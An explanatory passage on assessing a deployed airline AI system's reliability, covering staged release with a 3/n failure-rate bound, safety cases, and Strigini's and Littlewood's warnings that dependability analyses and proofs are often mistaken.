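A staged release lets the airline gather evidence from real use while limiting the harm. After n requests without a failure, the bound on the failure rate is 3/n, so the airline can expect at most about three failures in the next n requests if they are similar. It can start with 300 requests that staff check, then handle 300 more, then 600, then 1,200, doubling the total each time, and the same limit applies to each stage as long as nothing fails. This works for wrong refunds but not for harm that must never happen even once, such as losing the only copy of a database.

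A safety case is a written argument, based on such evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The airline's might combine the proof of the cap, tests on 3,000 distinct requests, a log that supports the operational profile and a rule that every update triggers new tests. Critics can then challenge a particular step, such as the assumption that the log includes enough storms.

Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, warns that expensive analyses supporting claims of very low accident probabilities are often mistaken. As with a proved bound on harm, the chance that the analysis is wrong can be far larger than the failure rate it gives. To judge how much to trust such analyses, a regulator needs records of how often earlier ones were wrong. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting these records even for formal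 proofs, so nobody knew how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false.
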